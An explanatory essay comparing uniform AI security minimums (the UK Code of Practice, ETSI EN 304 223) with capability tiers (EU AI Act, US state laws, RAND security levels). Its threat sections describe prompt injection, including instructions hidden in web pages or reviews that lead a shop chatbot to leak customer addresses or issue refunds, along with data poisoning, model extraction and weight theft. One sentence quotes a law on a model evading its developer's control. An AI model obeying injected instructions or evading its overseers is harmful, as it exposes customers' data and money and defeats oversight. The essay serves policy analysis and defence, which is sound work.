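# Uniform minimum requirements versus capability tiers in AI security rules

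## What AI security rules protect, and two ways to assign the duties

AI security rules set out how people who build or use artificial intelligence should protect it from theft, tampering and manipulation. Governments assign these duties in two ways. One is a single minimum standard for everybody, as in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard that developed from the Code and is usually called EN 304 223. The other applies duties only to models or companies above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act does this for the most capable general-purpose models, and so do recent laws in California, New York and Illinois.

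Suppose a furniture shop with twelve staff buys a chatbot from a software company and puts it on its website. The owner writes instructions for it (be polite, promise no discounts) and links it to the order records so that customers can ask where their sofa is. Nobody at the shop has ever trained a model. Suppose also that a laboratory with thousands of employees trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, and sells access to it. The software company may well be one of the laboratory's customers, in which case the shop's chatbot runs on the frontier model. Which security duties should each organization have?

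Under the UK government's Code, the laboratory is a developer because it creates an AI model; the term also covers anyone who adapts a model or system. The shop is a deployer, which the Code calls a "System Operator", because it uses somebody else's system. If the owner pays a contractor to retrain the model on old customer emails, the shop has adapted a model and becomes a developer as well. A laboratory that uses its own model in-house also has both roles.

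### What an attacker can go after

The laboratory's most valuable possession is its model weights, a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. In weight theft, an intruder or a dishonest employee copies the file. Whoever has the copy can run the model on any computers powerful enough, without asking the laboratory. The shop has no weights to lose, since its chatbot runs on someone else's servers.

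An attacker may get at the same asset without breaking in. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries through the interface the laboratory sells to customers, then uses the answers to reconstruct parts of the model or train an imitation. Limiting how fast each customer can query the model is an obvious defence, though an attacker with many accounts can weaken it. A related attack, model inversion, uses a model's answers to infer sensitive facts about its training data, which matters if that data included medical notes or private messages.

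Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants malicious material in the training data so that the finished model performs badly or behaves as the attacker wants. Because developers collect much of their data from the public web, the attacker may only need to publish the material online. The UK government warns in the Code that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The shop gets the flawed model from its supplier and has almost no means of detecting the problem.

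Prompt injection is the attack the shop should worry about most. A chatbot receives the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the customer's question and any documents it looks up as one stream of text, and current models cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker can therefore type in new instructions that override the operator's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, an email or a product review that the chatbot will read later.

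The damage from a prompt injection depends on the tools and data connected to the model. If the shop's chatbot can only look up opening hours, a successful injection produces an embarrassing reply. If it can read every order record, the same injection may give a stranger the home addresses of all the shop's customers, and if it can issue refunds, the injection may cost the shop money. The owner, or at least the software company, sets these permissions, and they have little to do with the capability of the underlying model.

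The two organisations share some risks but differ sharply on others. A thief seeking model weights has no reason to attack the shop. The shop may, however, be a much easier place to steal customer data than the laboratory.

### Security of AI and harm done with AI

Everything above is an attack on an AI system, and protecting against such attacks is the security of AI. Harm done with or by AI is a different subject. It includes someone using a working model to write malware or get help with a biological weapon, and a model doing damage that nobody asked for. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the 2024 consultation that led to the Code, covered only risks to AI and left the risks that stem from AI to other parts of government. It included frontier models, on the ground that every kind of AI needs security.

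American state legislators started instead with the most severe harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

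Stealing a model's weights is a security breach, like the theft of any trade secret, but it also removes most of the safeguards against misuse. A laboratory's filters, monitoring and account closures work only on its own servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. The copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo that with a modest amount of further training.

For this reason, both kinds of rule cover weights. The Code has a provision on proportionate protection for weights that may be confidential. The Illinois law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Both states also list unauthorised access to weights among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, but only where it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence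 service secretly copying a frontier model, arguably the theft that security specialists fear most, would not by itself meet that definition.

### Floors, tiers and the four lines

A universal floor, also called a uniform minimum or a baseline, is a set of minimum security requirements that applies to every developer and deployer, whatever the model's capability or the company's size. The duties still vary by role. The Code gives the laboratory more to do than the shop, and it leaves out academics whose systems will never leave the research stage and vendors who only resell models.

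A tier is a group of models or developers, defined by a threshold, to which extra duties apply. Legislators and companies have used four kinds of threshold.

**Training compute** is the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. The trade journalist Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining frontier model* that compute is easy to count and hard to fake. Legislators favour it for that reason. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

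**Tested capability** is what a model can do in tests, for example whether it gives serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Companies use this line in their own safety policies. OpenAI grades its models against "High" and "Critical" thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and in August 2025 it rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 High for biology. Tested capability is the most direct of the four lines because capability is what people are worried about, but somebody has to design the tests and run them honestly.

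**Company revenue** is a proxy for the ability to pay. All three American states define a "large" frontier developer as one whose annual gross revenue exceeded $500 million. New York and Illinois include affiliates' revenue in that total.

Rules can assign duties by **use**, so the same model might carry heavy duties when it advises on a patient's treatment and light ones when it recommends sofas. The bipartisan AI task force of the US House of Representatives preferred this approach in its December 2024 report, according to Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group. The EU AI Act also uses it, in its separate category of "high-risk" systems.

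In practice, legislators combine the two approaches. The EU AI Act's upper tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, is based in principle on capability and covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But the Act presumes a model has that capability once its training passes a certain amount of compute. New York and Illinois use compute and revenue to decide which companies have the fullest duties, then require those companies to set their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities become dangerous.

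### What 10^25 operations means

A training operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as a single addition or multiplication, that a computer performs while the model learns. Engineers abbreviate "floating-point operations" to FLOP. Training passes text through the model, measures the error in its predictions and nudges every weight to reduce that error, so the total grows with both the number of weights and the amount of text. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

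6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

Double the text and the total is 1.2 × 10^25.

Three amounts of computation matter in the current rules, and the gaps between them are larger than they look when written as powers of ten. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would reach 10^23 operations in under three hours, 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in nearly four months.

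The European Commission's guidelines use the lowest figure, 10^23, to help decide whether a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. The American states start at 10^26, and they count the operations a developer spends on the original run and on later modifications, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). The tenfold gap between the Act's systemic-risk threshold and the American one substantially changes who is covered. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 as of June 2025, and far fewer were above 10^26.

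### The regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Who is covered | Line | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice | Developers, deployers and those who control the data, for any AI system meant for deployment | None (universal floor) | No, voluntary |
| EN 304 223 | Developers, deployers and those who control the data, for any AI system meant for deployment | None (universal floor) | No, a standard that organisations may adopt |
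| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of general-purpose models, with further duties for systemic risk | 10^23 operations as a guide to "general-purpose"; above 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones | Above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for "large" | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones | Above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for "large" | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
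| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones | Above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for "large" | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, some duties a year later |

The dates in the last column need some care because the state laws are so new. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law firm Goodwin describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's amended act followed in March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's published code. Illinois followed in July 2026. Its requirement of an annual independent audit takes effect in January 2028, and Latham & Watkins note in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the other two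 states have no equivalent. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the European standard. Endorsement makes it a national standard but not law, and the Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind it in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

Both universal floors in the table are voluntary, while all four tiers have the force of law or soon will, and this difference could distort a comparison of the two approaches. If small firms ignore the Code, it may be because nobody can make them follow it, so their noncompliance would be weak evidence of how a compulsory floor would work.

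Supporters of the two approaches disagree on four questions. For the laboratory, they disagree about whether compute and revenue identify the developers whose models are actually dangerous, and about where to set the thresholds. A threshold that is too high, or that better training methods allow developers to stay below, leaves a capable model with no special duties, while one that is too low burdens companies that pose no unusual risk. For the shop, they disagree about whether the attacks and accidents that really happen come from lapses that basic precautions would have prevented, and about how much work a universal minimum would create. The shop has twelve people and no security department, so time spent on documentation would be taken from selling furniture.

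The remaining dispute is about whether a universal minimum displaces stronger safeguards for the most capable models. It might do so by taking up legislators' attention, by giving large developers a modest standard to point to, or through preemption, the rule by which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September 2026 US Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Whether that draft strengthened or weakened frontier safeguards would depend on how the federal duties compared with the state ones they replaced.

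## The case for one minimum standard for everyone: the UK Code and the ETSI standard

The case for a universal minimum standard starts from the finding that many vulnerabilities are common to all kinds of AI. This finding came from a risk assessment that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry in charge of AI policy, commissioned to prepare its Code. The assessors drew on two literature reviews and a series of interviews, and found vulnerabilities at every stage of an AI system's life. In its 2024 consultation, the UK government described the threats to different AI technologies as "broadly similar to each other". For example, an attacker can poison the training data of a bank's fraud detector or a frontier model, or get into either through a carelessly shared password. If the weaknesses are much the same, one list of precautions can cover them.

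The finding concerns kinds of weakness, though, and the possible losses differ enormously. A bank whose fraud detector leaks has to build a new one, but a laboratory whose frontier weights leak has lost control of a model that the thief can strip of its safeguards. The research is therefore good support for having everyone address the same topics, but much weaker support for expecting everyone to address them equally thoroughly, and the drafters did not expect it of them.

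The government also had a reason to look past the model, since much of an AI system's complexity lies outside it. For the furniture shop's chatbot, a laboratory trained the model, a software company wrote the code that connects it to the website and the order records, and the shop supplied the instructions and the customer data. An attacker who wants the customers' addresses will target whichever of these is easiest to break into. A minimum standard for everyone covers all three, whereas a law that begins at 10^26 training operations covers the laboratory but misses the software company, whose code determines what the chatbot can reach.

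This weakest-link argument works better against some attackers than others, because a minimum standard raises the weakest link only to that minimum. A criminal who sends the same malicious message to thousands of shops will probably skip the ones that took basic precautions, but a foreign intelligence service that wants a particular laboratory's model weights will not move on to an easier target.

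A minimum standard is also meant to help buyers. Most firms in a government survey either expected no particular security features from their AI suppliers or were unsure what to expect. A buyer who cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one has no reason to pay more for the secure one, so a supplier who spends money on security risks losing to a cheaper rival. The government responded by publishing minimum requirements that buyers can write into contracts and testing firms can check products against. It hoped that suppliers would then compete on security. The shop gets little of this benefit from a law that covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, because its supplier is unlikely to be that large.

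### How a set of guidelines became a European standard

The text went through five versions in just over two years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the first in November 2023 as guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. DSIT then needed to turn advice into a list of actions for named groups of people. The drafters mostly collected existing advice. DSIT asked Mindgard, an AI security company, to review existing recommendations from governments and industry, and Mindgard found 45 distinct ones in 67 publications, with a good deal of overlap.

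The draft Code had 12 principles and went out for consultation on 15 May 2024. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) describes the changes officials made before publishing the final version on 31 January 2025. They added a thirteenth principle on disposing of old models and data, a provision on confidential model weights, and a broad duty to build systems that withstand attack. They also widened the definition of "developer" to include anyone who adapts a model.

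DSIT also removed some specifics from the draft. The draft required organisations to review their security training material at least every six months, but the final Code requires only regular review. The draft also recommended red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would. DSIT replaced the testing provisions with shorter ones, including a recommendation to use independent security testers, because some respondents found the originals too prescriptive and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. This is a drawback of writing one standard for everyone. Red teaming is routine at frontier laboratories but unusual at a business like a furniture shop, and a standard that both can follow tends to leave out measures that only the laboratories can carry out.

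DSIT next took the Code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It preferred ETSI to other standards bodies because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To become a European standard, or "European Norm", the specification then had to pass a ballot of national standards organisations. Hall describes how bodies such as the British Standards Institution gather comments from stakeholders and vote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post she wrote as a DSIT official. The ballot ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on the last day.

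The published standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), differs very little from the UK Code. ETSI renumbered the provisions, so that the Code's 2.6 became 5.1.2-6, and extended the definition of a deployer to cover whoever maintains a system. It also added notes matching the roles to those in the EU AI Act. A developer can be a "provider" under the Act, and a deployer can become one by changing the system. These notes help a company identify its role under both documents, but complying with the standard does not amount to complying with the Act. ETSI followed the Code so closely that the standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

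The British government promised, on the web page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), to bring the Code into line with the European standard. The trade association techUK reported in January 2026 that the update would come soon, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). In May 2026 the web page still listed only the original January 2025 publication. Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026) also describe the January 2025 Code as the voluntary minimum in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide. The delay makes little practical difference, because a firm that follows either text has very nearly followed the other.

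Adoption by countries is easier to establish than adoption by companies. Slovenia's standards body published its edition of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) on 6 January 2026, and Estonia's EVS also lists the standard. Every national body had until September to endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standard of its own. The British government said in 2024 that it intended to monitor how many organisations took up the Code and whether it worked, but the Code's web page gives no figures.

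### What the thirteen principles require

The principles cover an AI system from the decision to build it until its owner switches it off. The Code names the groups mainly responsible for each principle. These groups include developers, deployers and "data custodians", who control the data a system uses and set the policies for that data.

| Phase | Principles | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
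| Secure design | 1. Teach staff about AI threats | Developers, deployers, data custodians |
| | 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, deployers |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, deployers, data custodians |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure; 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, deployers |
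| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and people affected | Mostly deployers, with information from developers |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Keep up with updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, deployers |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, deployers, with data custodians involved |

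Each of the Code's principles has numbered provisions, 72 in all. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations. The Code is voluntary, but according to DSIT, an organisation that seeks to follow it should meet at least every "shall".

The recommendations tend to fall on work that takes skill and time. Every provision on the supply chain contains a "shall", but only one of the four on monitoring does. Provision 12.1 requires deployers to "log system and user actions", while 12.2 only recommends that they analyse the logs. A deployer can therefore comply fully without ever checking its logs for attacks. Similarly, the testing principle requires tests but only recommends independent testers.

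Several of the requirements closely match the attacks that chatbots and models face. The most useful against prompt injection is provision 2.6, which applies when an AI system interacts with other systems or data. Developers and deployers must ensure that the system's permissions "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". Security engineers call this least privilege. For example, the furniture shop's delivery chatbot could look up the order of the customer it is talking to, but could not browse other customers' orders or issue refunds. The provision limits what an attacker gains from a successful injection but does not prevent the injection itself.

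Provision 6.2 requires developers who sell access through an application programming interface (API), the connection through which a customer's software sends queries to a model, to apply "controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API". The Code's example is a limit on the rate of queries, which helps defend against model extraction. Provision 6.3 requires developers to create "dedicated environments for development and model tuning activities", separated from everything else by technical barriers. An intruder who takes over the company's public website should then be unable to reach the training data. Provision 8.2 addresses data poisoning by requiring developers to record where public training data came from and how they obtained it. If someone later reports a poisoned website, the developer can check whether its model was trained on it, although the record cannot prevent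 the poisoning.

Provision 9.1 requires developers to ensure that everything they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". Deployers must then test the system, with the developer's support, before they put it into use.

These duties may be more than the shop's owner expects. As a deployer, the shop must write down what the chatbot is for and what could go wrong, check its supplier, keep an inventory of its AI assets, publish a policy for people who want to report security flaws, prepare and test an incident plan, and tell customers how it uses their data. Read literally, provision 7.3 also requires it to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use. A shop with twelve staff could hardly do that for a frontier model, so in practice it would have to rely on the software company. Most organisations that answered the consultation's question on costs expected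 the Code to have financial implications for them.

The laboratory has more duties because it is a developer as well as a deployer. It keeps an audit trail for its models, data sets and prompts, publishes cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints that let customers check that a component is genuine), and sends out security updates.

### Where the text bends, and what it leaves open for a frontier laboratory

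A uniform standard can still require different amounts of effort, and the drafters allowed for this in several places. Provision 3.1.3 requires deployers to apply controls to the risks they find, taking into account factors including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The draft recommended that they "seek to" apply controls, and the final version made this a requirement but kept the reference to cost. So the shop must address each risk it identifies, but it may choose low-cost controls.

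Provision 5.4.2 similarly requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights could be confidential. If the shop has retrained a small model on old customer emails, access controls and an encrypted disk would probably be enough. The requirement doesn't cover weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, because they aren't confidential. The UK government also notes more generally that some provisions are less applicable to open-source models.

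Frontier AI is expressly in scope, so the same brief requirement applies to a laboratory whose weights a foreign intelligence service would like to have. How much protection that laboratory needs depends largely on the word "proportionate", which the Code does not define. The laboratory could measure proportionality against its own potential loss, which is roughly the cost of training the model plus some lost sales. That leads to the kind of protection companies give to any valuable trade secret. Or it could consider the harm a thief might do with the model, most of which would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. That would justify far more expensive defences. Provision 3.1.3 refers to an organisation's own risk tolerance, which fits the narrower reading better.

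The Code also does not specify what kind of attacker the protections should withstand. One laboratory might encrypt its weights and require a second login step, while another might keep them on machines with no outside connection and require two employees to approve every copy. Both could declare that they comply, although only the second laboratory's protections would seriously hinder a competent spy.

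Supporters of a single minimum standard reasonably reply that lawmakers often use flexible words, because a fixed rule would be excessive for a shop or inadequate for a laboratory. British data protection law requires "appropriate" security, and the word has acquired a meaning over the years because the Information Commissioner's Office issues guidance and fines companies that fall short. But the Code has no such regulator, so each laboratory decides for itself what counts as proportionate.

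The Code has other gaps at the frontier because its subject is the security of AI. The tests in provision 9.1 are security tests, so a model could pass them and still give expert help with a biological weapon. Provision 6.5 requires a plan for handling incidents, but no provision requires reporting them to the government. These gaps are not really drafting errors, since the government left harm done with AI to other officials and, at the time, separately promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models.

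The Code has an implementation guide that gives some help with its vaguer provisions. DSIT commissioned it from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, after consultation respondents asked for more detail. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed it, and so did the Information Commissioner's Office, according to the NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. ETSI has its own version, TR 104 128. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that further ETSI guidance, TR 104 159, will deal with the risks of generative AI. All of this guidance is advisory, and ETSI lists its guide among the references that a company does not need in order to conform.

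### The consultation, and why the government did not regulate

DSIT received 123 responses to its consultation, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Its central question was whether respondents agreed with the plan to write a voluntary Code and then take it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. Of the 116 who answered, 80% said yes, 11% said no and 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

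These high figures show that people who follow AI security closely liked the draft. They are weaker evidence for preferring a uniform minimum to duties that rise with capability. Respondents selected themselves, and many were trade bodies that each spoke for a whole membership. More importantly, the questionnaire did not ask anyone to choose between the two approaches, so a respondent who wanted both could have answered yes.

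The 11% who said no (about 13 respondents) also disagreed with each other. Some thought the world did not need another standard, while others wanted the government to make the security requirements compulsory immediately. A few supporters of the plan thought the requirements should become compulsory later.

Respondents were much less happy with the level of detail. When DSIT asked whether the Code was detailed enough to improve security, 45% of 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half, and cited the level of support when it explained why it would not add more detailed provisions. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail. The department put the extra material in the implementation guide because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive. That choice matters for frontier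 AI because a more detailed Code might have defined "proportionate".

In Annex E of the 2024 consultation, the government had explained why it preferred a voluntary code. Officials compared the options on cost, likely effectiveness, ease of implementation, side effects, fit with other countries' approaches, fairness between firms and the effect on innovation. They kept regulation "under consideration" but wanted to understand the evidence more fully and build international agreement on baseline requirements first. Of the 98 respondents who gave a view on this analysis, 64% agreed with it and 20% did not. Those who disagreed frequently supported compulsory requirements, while fewer comments supported the view that regulation would be burdensome, particularly for smaller companies.

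The evidence argument is somewhat persuasive. The risk assessment found only 22 attacks on AI systems, most of them demonstrations by researchers, and most of the published research came from universities. But a voluntary Code will be slow to produce better evidence if nobody measures who follows it.

The international argument looks stronger, because Britain had already taken this approach with internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. It published a voluntary code for them in 2018, ETSI then produced a standard, and the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act later built on the code and made security requirements compulsory. An official who wanted a binding minimum for AI might well begin with a voluntary one, and the UK government said it would keep working with stakeholders to determine whether AI needed regulatory action.

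Officials' rejection of two options in Annex E does not fit well with the argument about buyers. They considered having AI developers fill in a guide for their customers that set out the steps they had taken to secure a product. They dropped it because of the burden on organisations and possible legal liability, and because they doubted that it would improve practice more than a Code. They also declined to create a certification scheme, because they thought industry should lead any such scheme and international agreement on the requirements had to come first. But if the shop's owner cannot judge security, a certificate would help, whereas a Code that suppliers may follow without telling anyone or proving it does not help much.

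### Checking whether anyone complies

ETSI is addressing this problem with a companion document, TS 104 216, which gives guidance on evaluating an AI system against the provisions of EN 304 223. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. A conformance assessment specification like this one turns each provision into something a tester can check, so that two testers examining the same product should reach the same verdict.

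ETSI's specification TS 103 701 sets out how to test consumer devices against its baseline standard. The manufacturer declares which provisions the product meets and supplies the technical details, and the tester then checks both the paperwork and the device. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* points out that a test of this kind can be a path to a public label. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has an IT Security Label, which shoppers can look for without reading the standard. It opened applications in December 2021, starting with broadband routers and email services.

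A label for AI products would bring the minimum standard closer to what its supporters promise. Hall expects organisations to cite EN 304 223 in procurement and supplier requirements, and to produce audit evidence more easily. With a label, the software company that sells the shop its chatbot could show a test report instead of just making claims on its website. For now, conformity assessment is optional. ETSI lists TS 104 216 as a useful reference that companies do not need for conformance, so a company can still declare that it meets the standard based only on its own judgment.

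How well the testing works will depend on the provision. A tester can establish in minutes whether a company has published a policy for reporting security flaws. Least privilege takes longer to check, but the tester can do it by listing everything the chatbot can read or change and asking what each permission is for. The duty to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks is much harder to test, because no developer can currently guarantee that they will. The Code warns in provision 3.4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls their owners apply. A tester can report little more than which attacks failed on the day.

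Hall describes the European standard's requirements as clear and testable, which is mostly fair for the furniture shop but not for a frontier laboratory with confidential weights. Unless the test method sets a benchmark for "proportionate", an assessor will have to decide personally whether the laboratory's defences should stop an amateur, a criminal gang or a foreign state.

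## The case for duties that rise with capability: the EU's systemic-risk tier

Supporters of tiered duties want the rules to specify which attackers each developer must keep out, because the right answer for a frontier laboratory would make no sense for a furniture shop. Their argument starts with what a thief gains by stealing a model's weights, which *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines. Training a leading model takes a great deal of data, computing power and skill, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights skips all of that. Running the stolen model takes only its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power that RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

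The harm from a theft therefore depends on what the model can do. The shop's retrained model would give a thief some personal data and a chatbot that can answer questions about sofas, while a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would give the thief that ability.

Most of the second loss would fall on strangers, so the laboratory has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a defence costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. Even if theft destroyed the entire value of a $200 million model, the defence would save the laboratory only 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million a year on average, so it would sensibly not buy it. If the thief could also do $5 billion of damage to other people, the average saving to everyone would be 0.01 × $5.2 billion = $52 million a year, far more than the defence costs. A legal duty makes the laboratory buy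 it. The same duty on the shop would be a waste, because no thief could do billions of dollars of damage with its model.

More valuable models should also attract better attackers, and RAND planned for high-priority operations by states, a threat that commercial companies seldom discuss. The public evidence for this claim is thin. RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, or arguably two, and neither appears to have involved spies. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023 when a copy appeared online, and Mistral blamed its 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. But an intelligence service would be unlikely to post its copy publicly, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring. RAND relied mainly on past attacks on other kinds of digital system.

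The burden of stopping such attackers is easier to document. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings meant to protect trained models from the most advanced states. Data diodes, which physically limit traffic to one direction, separate parts of the system, and engineers use mathematical proof to check the critical components. Companies could build these facilities now with proven technology, but operators would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A standard that every shop and software company can meet has to require far less.

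### RAND's five security levels

Before 2024, a laboratory could promise "strong security" without outsiders knowing what it meant. RAND wanted to give policymakers and companies' security teams a common vocabulary. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, then identified 38 ways to gain access to model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for each category of attacker, and RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match.

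| Level | Attacker the defences should withstand | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
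| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The measures accumulate with each level. The lower levels consist largely of standard good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, prompt software updates and encryption. At SL3, RAND expects interfaces that let approved software use the weights without letting anyone copy them. Levels near the top add isolated networks and hard limits on how fast data can leave the building. Those limits work because the weights are so large. If they take up one terabyte and the servers can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice.

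The levels are expert judgements rather than measurements. RAND describes its attacker categories as points along a continuum, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. A laboratory's SL3 defences should usually stop a criminal gang, but they are not guaranteed to.

RAND has since applied the five levels to algorithmic insights, the discoveries that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. These are harder to guard than weights because an engineer can leave with them in their head. Other work concerns the highest level, SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including laboratory decision-makers and data centre operators, are writing a standard for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach it. The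 work is urgent largely because a company cannot add a secure building or custom hardware in the month after it discovers that its new model is dangerous.

Laboratories do not publish their security levels, but they appear to be some distance from SL5. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories had roughly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* more recently put them at about SL3, which is not designed to stop a well-resourced state. If these outsiders' estimates are roughly right, the strongest argument for tiers also implies that the laboratories' present defences are inadequate.

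### Laboratories' own thresholds

Before any law required it, several laboratories had committed in their safety frameworks to protect a model more strongly once it crossed a capability threshold they had set. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale, recommending security of about SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction and higher levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. The extra protection for research ability makes sense if a thief could use the stolen model to build a better one.

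Anthropic numbers its own standards separately. In May 2025 it applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic said its new controls included two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on outgoing data. It designed them to stop criminal groups and most insiders, and said they did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers.

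These policies show that graded security is workable, at least for companies with large security departments. But they have an obvious weakness as a substitute for law, because the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the policy when it becomes inconvenient.

### How the AI Act sorts models

Someone who supports extra duties for the most capable models can also support basic security duties for everyone else, such as requiring a furniture shop to limit what its chatbot can read. EU legislators, however, included very few security requirements in the AI Act's lower tier for general-purpose models.

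Article 53 requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document the model for regulators, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same duties, and none concerns cyber security. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations could leave the weights on a badly protected server without breaching Article 53. Other law might still apply, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general.

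Article 51 creates the upper tier and sets a capability test for it. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet that test, but the presumption does not replace it.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. A developer that reserves enough chips for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows before training starts that it will cross the threshold, so its notice is due long before release. The developer may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute, for example because most of the compute went into a failed experiment that produced a mediocre model. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the upper tier.

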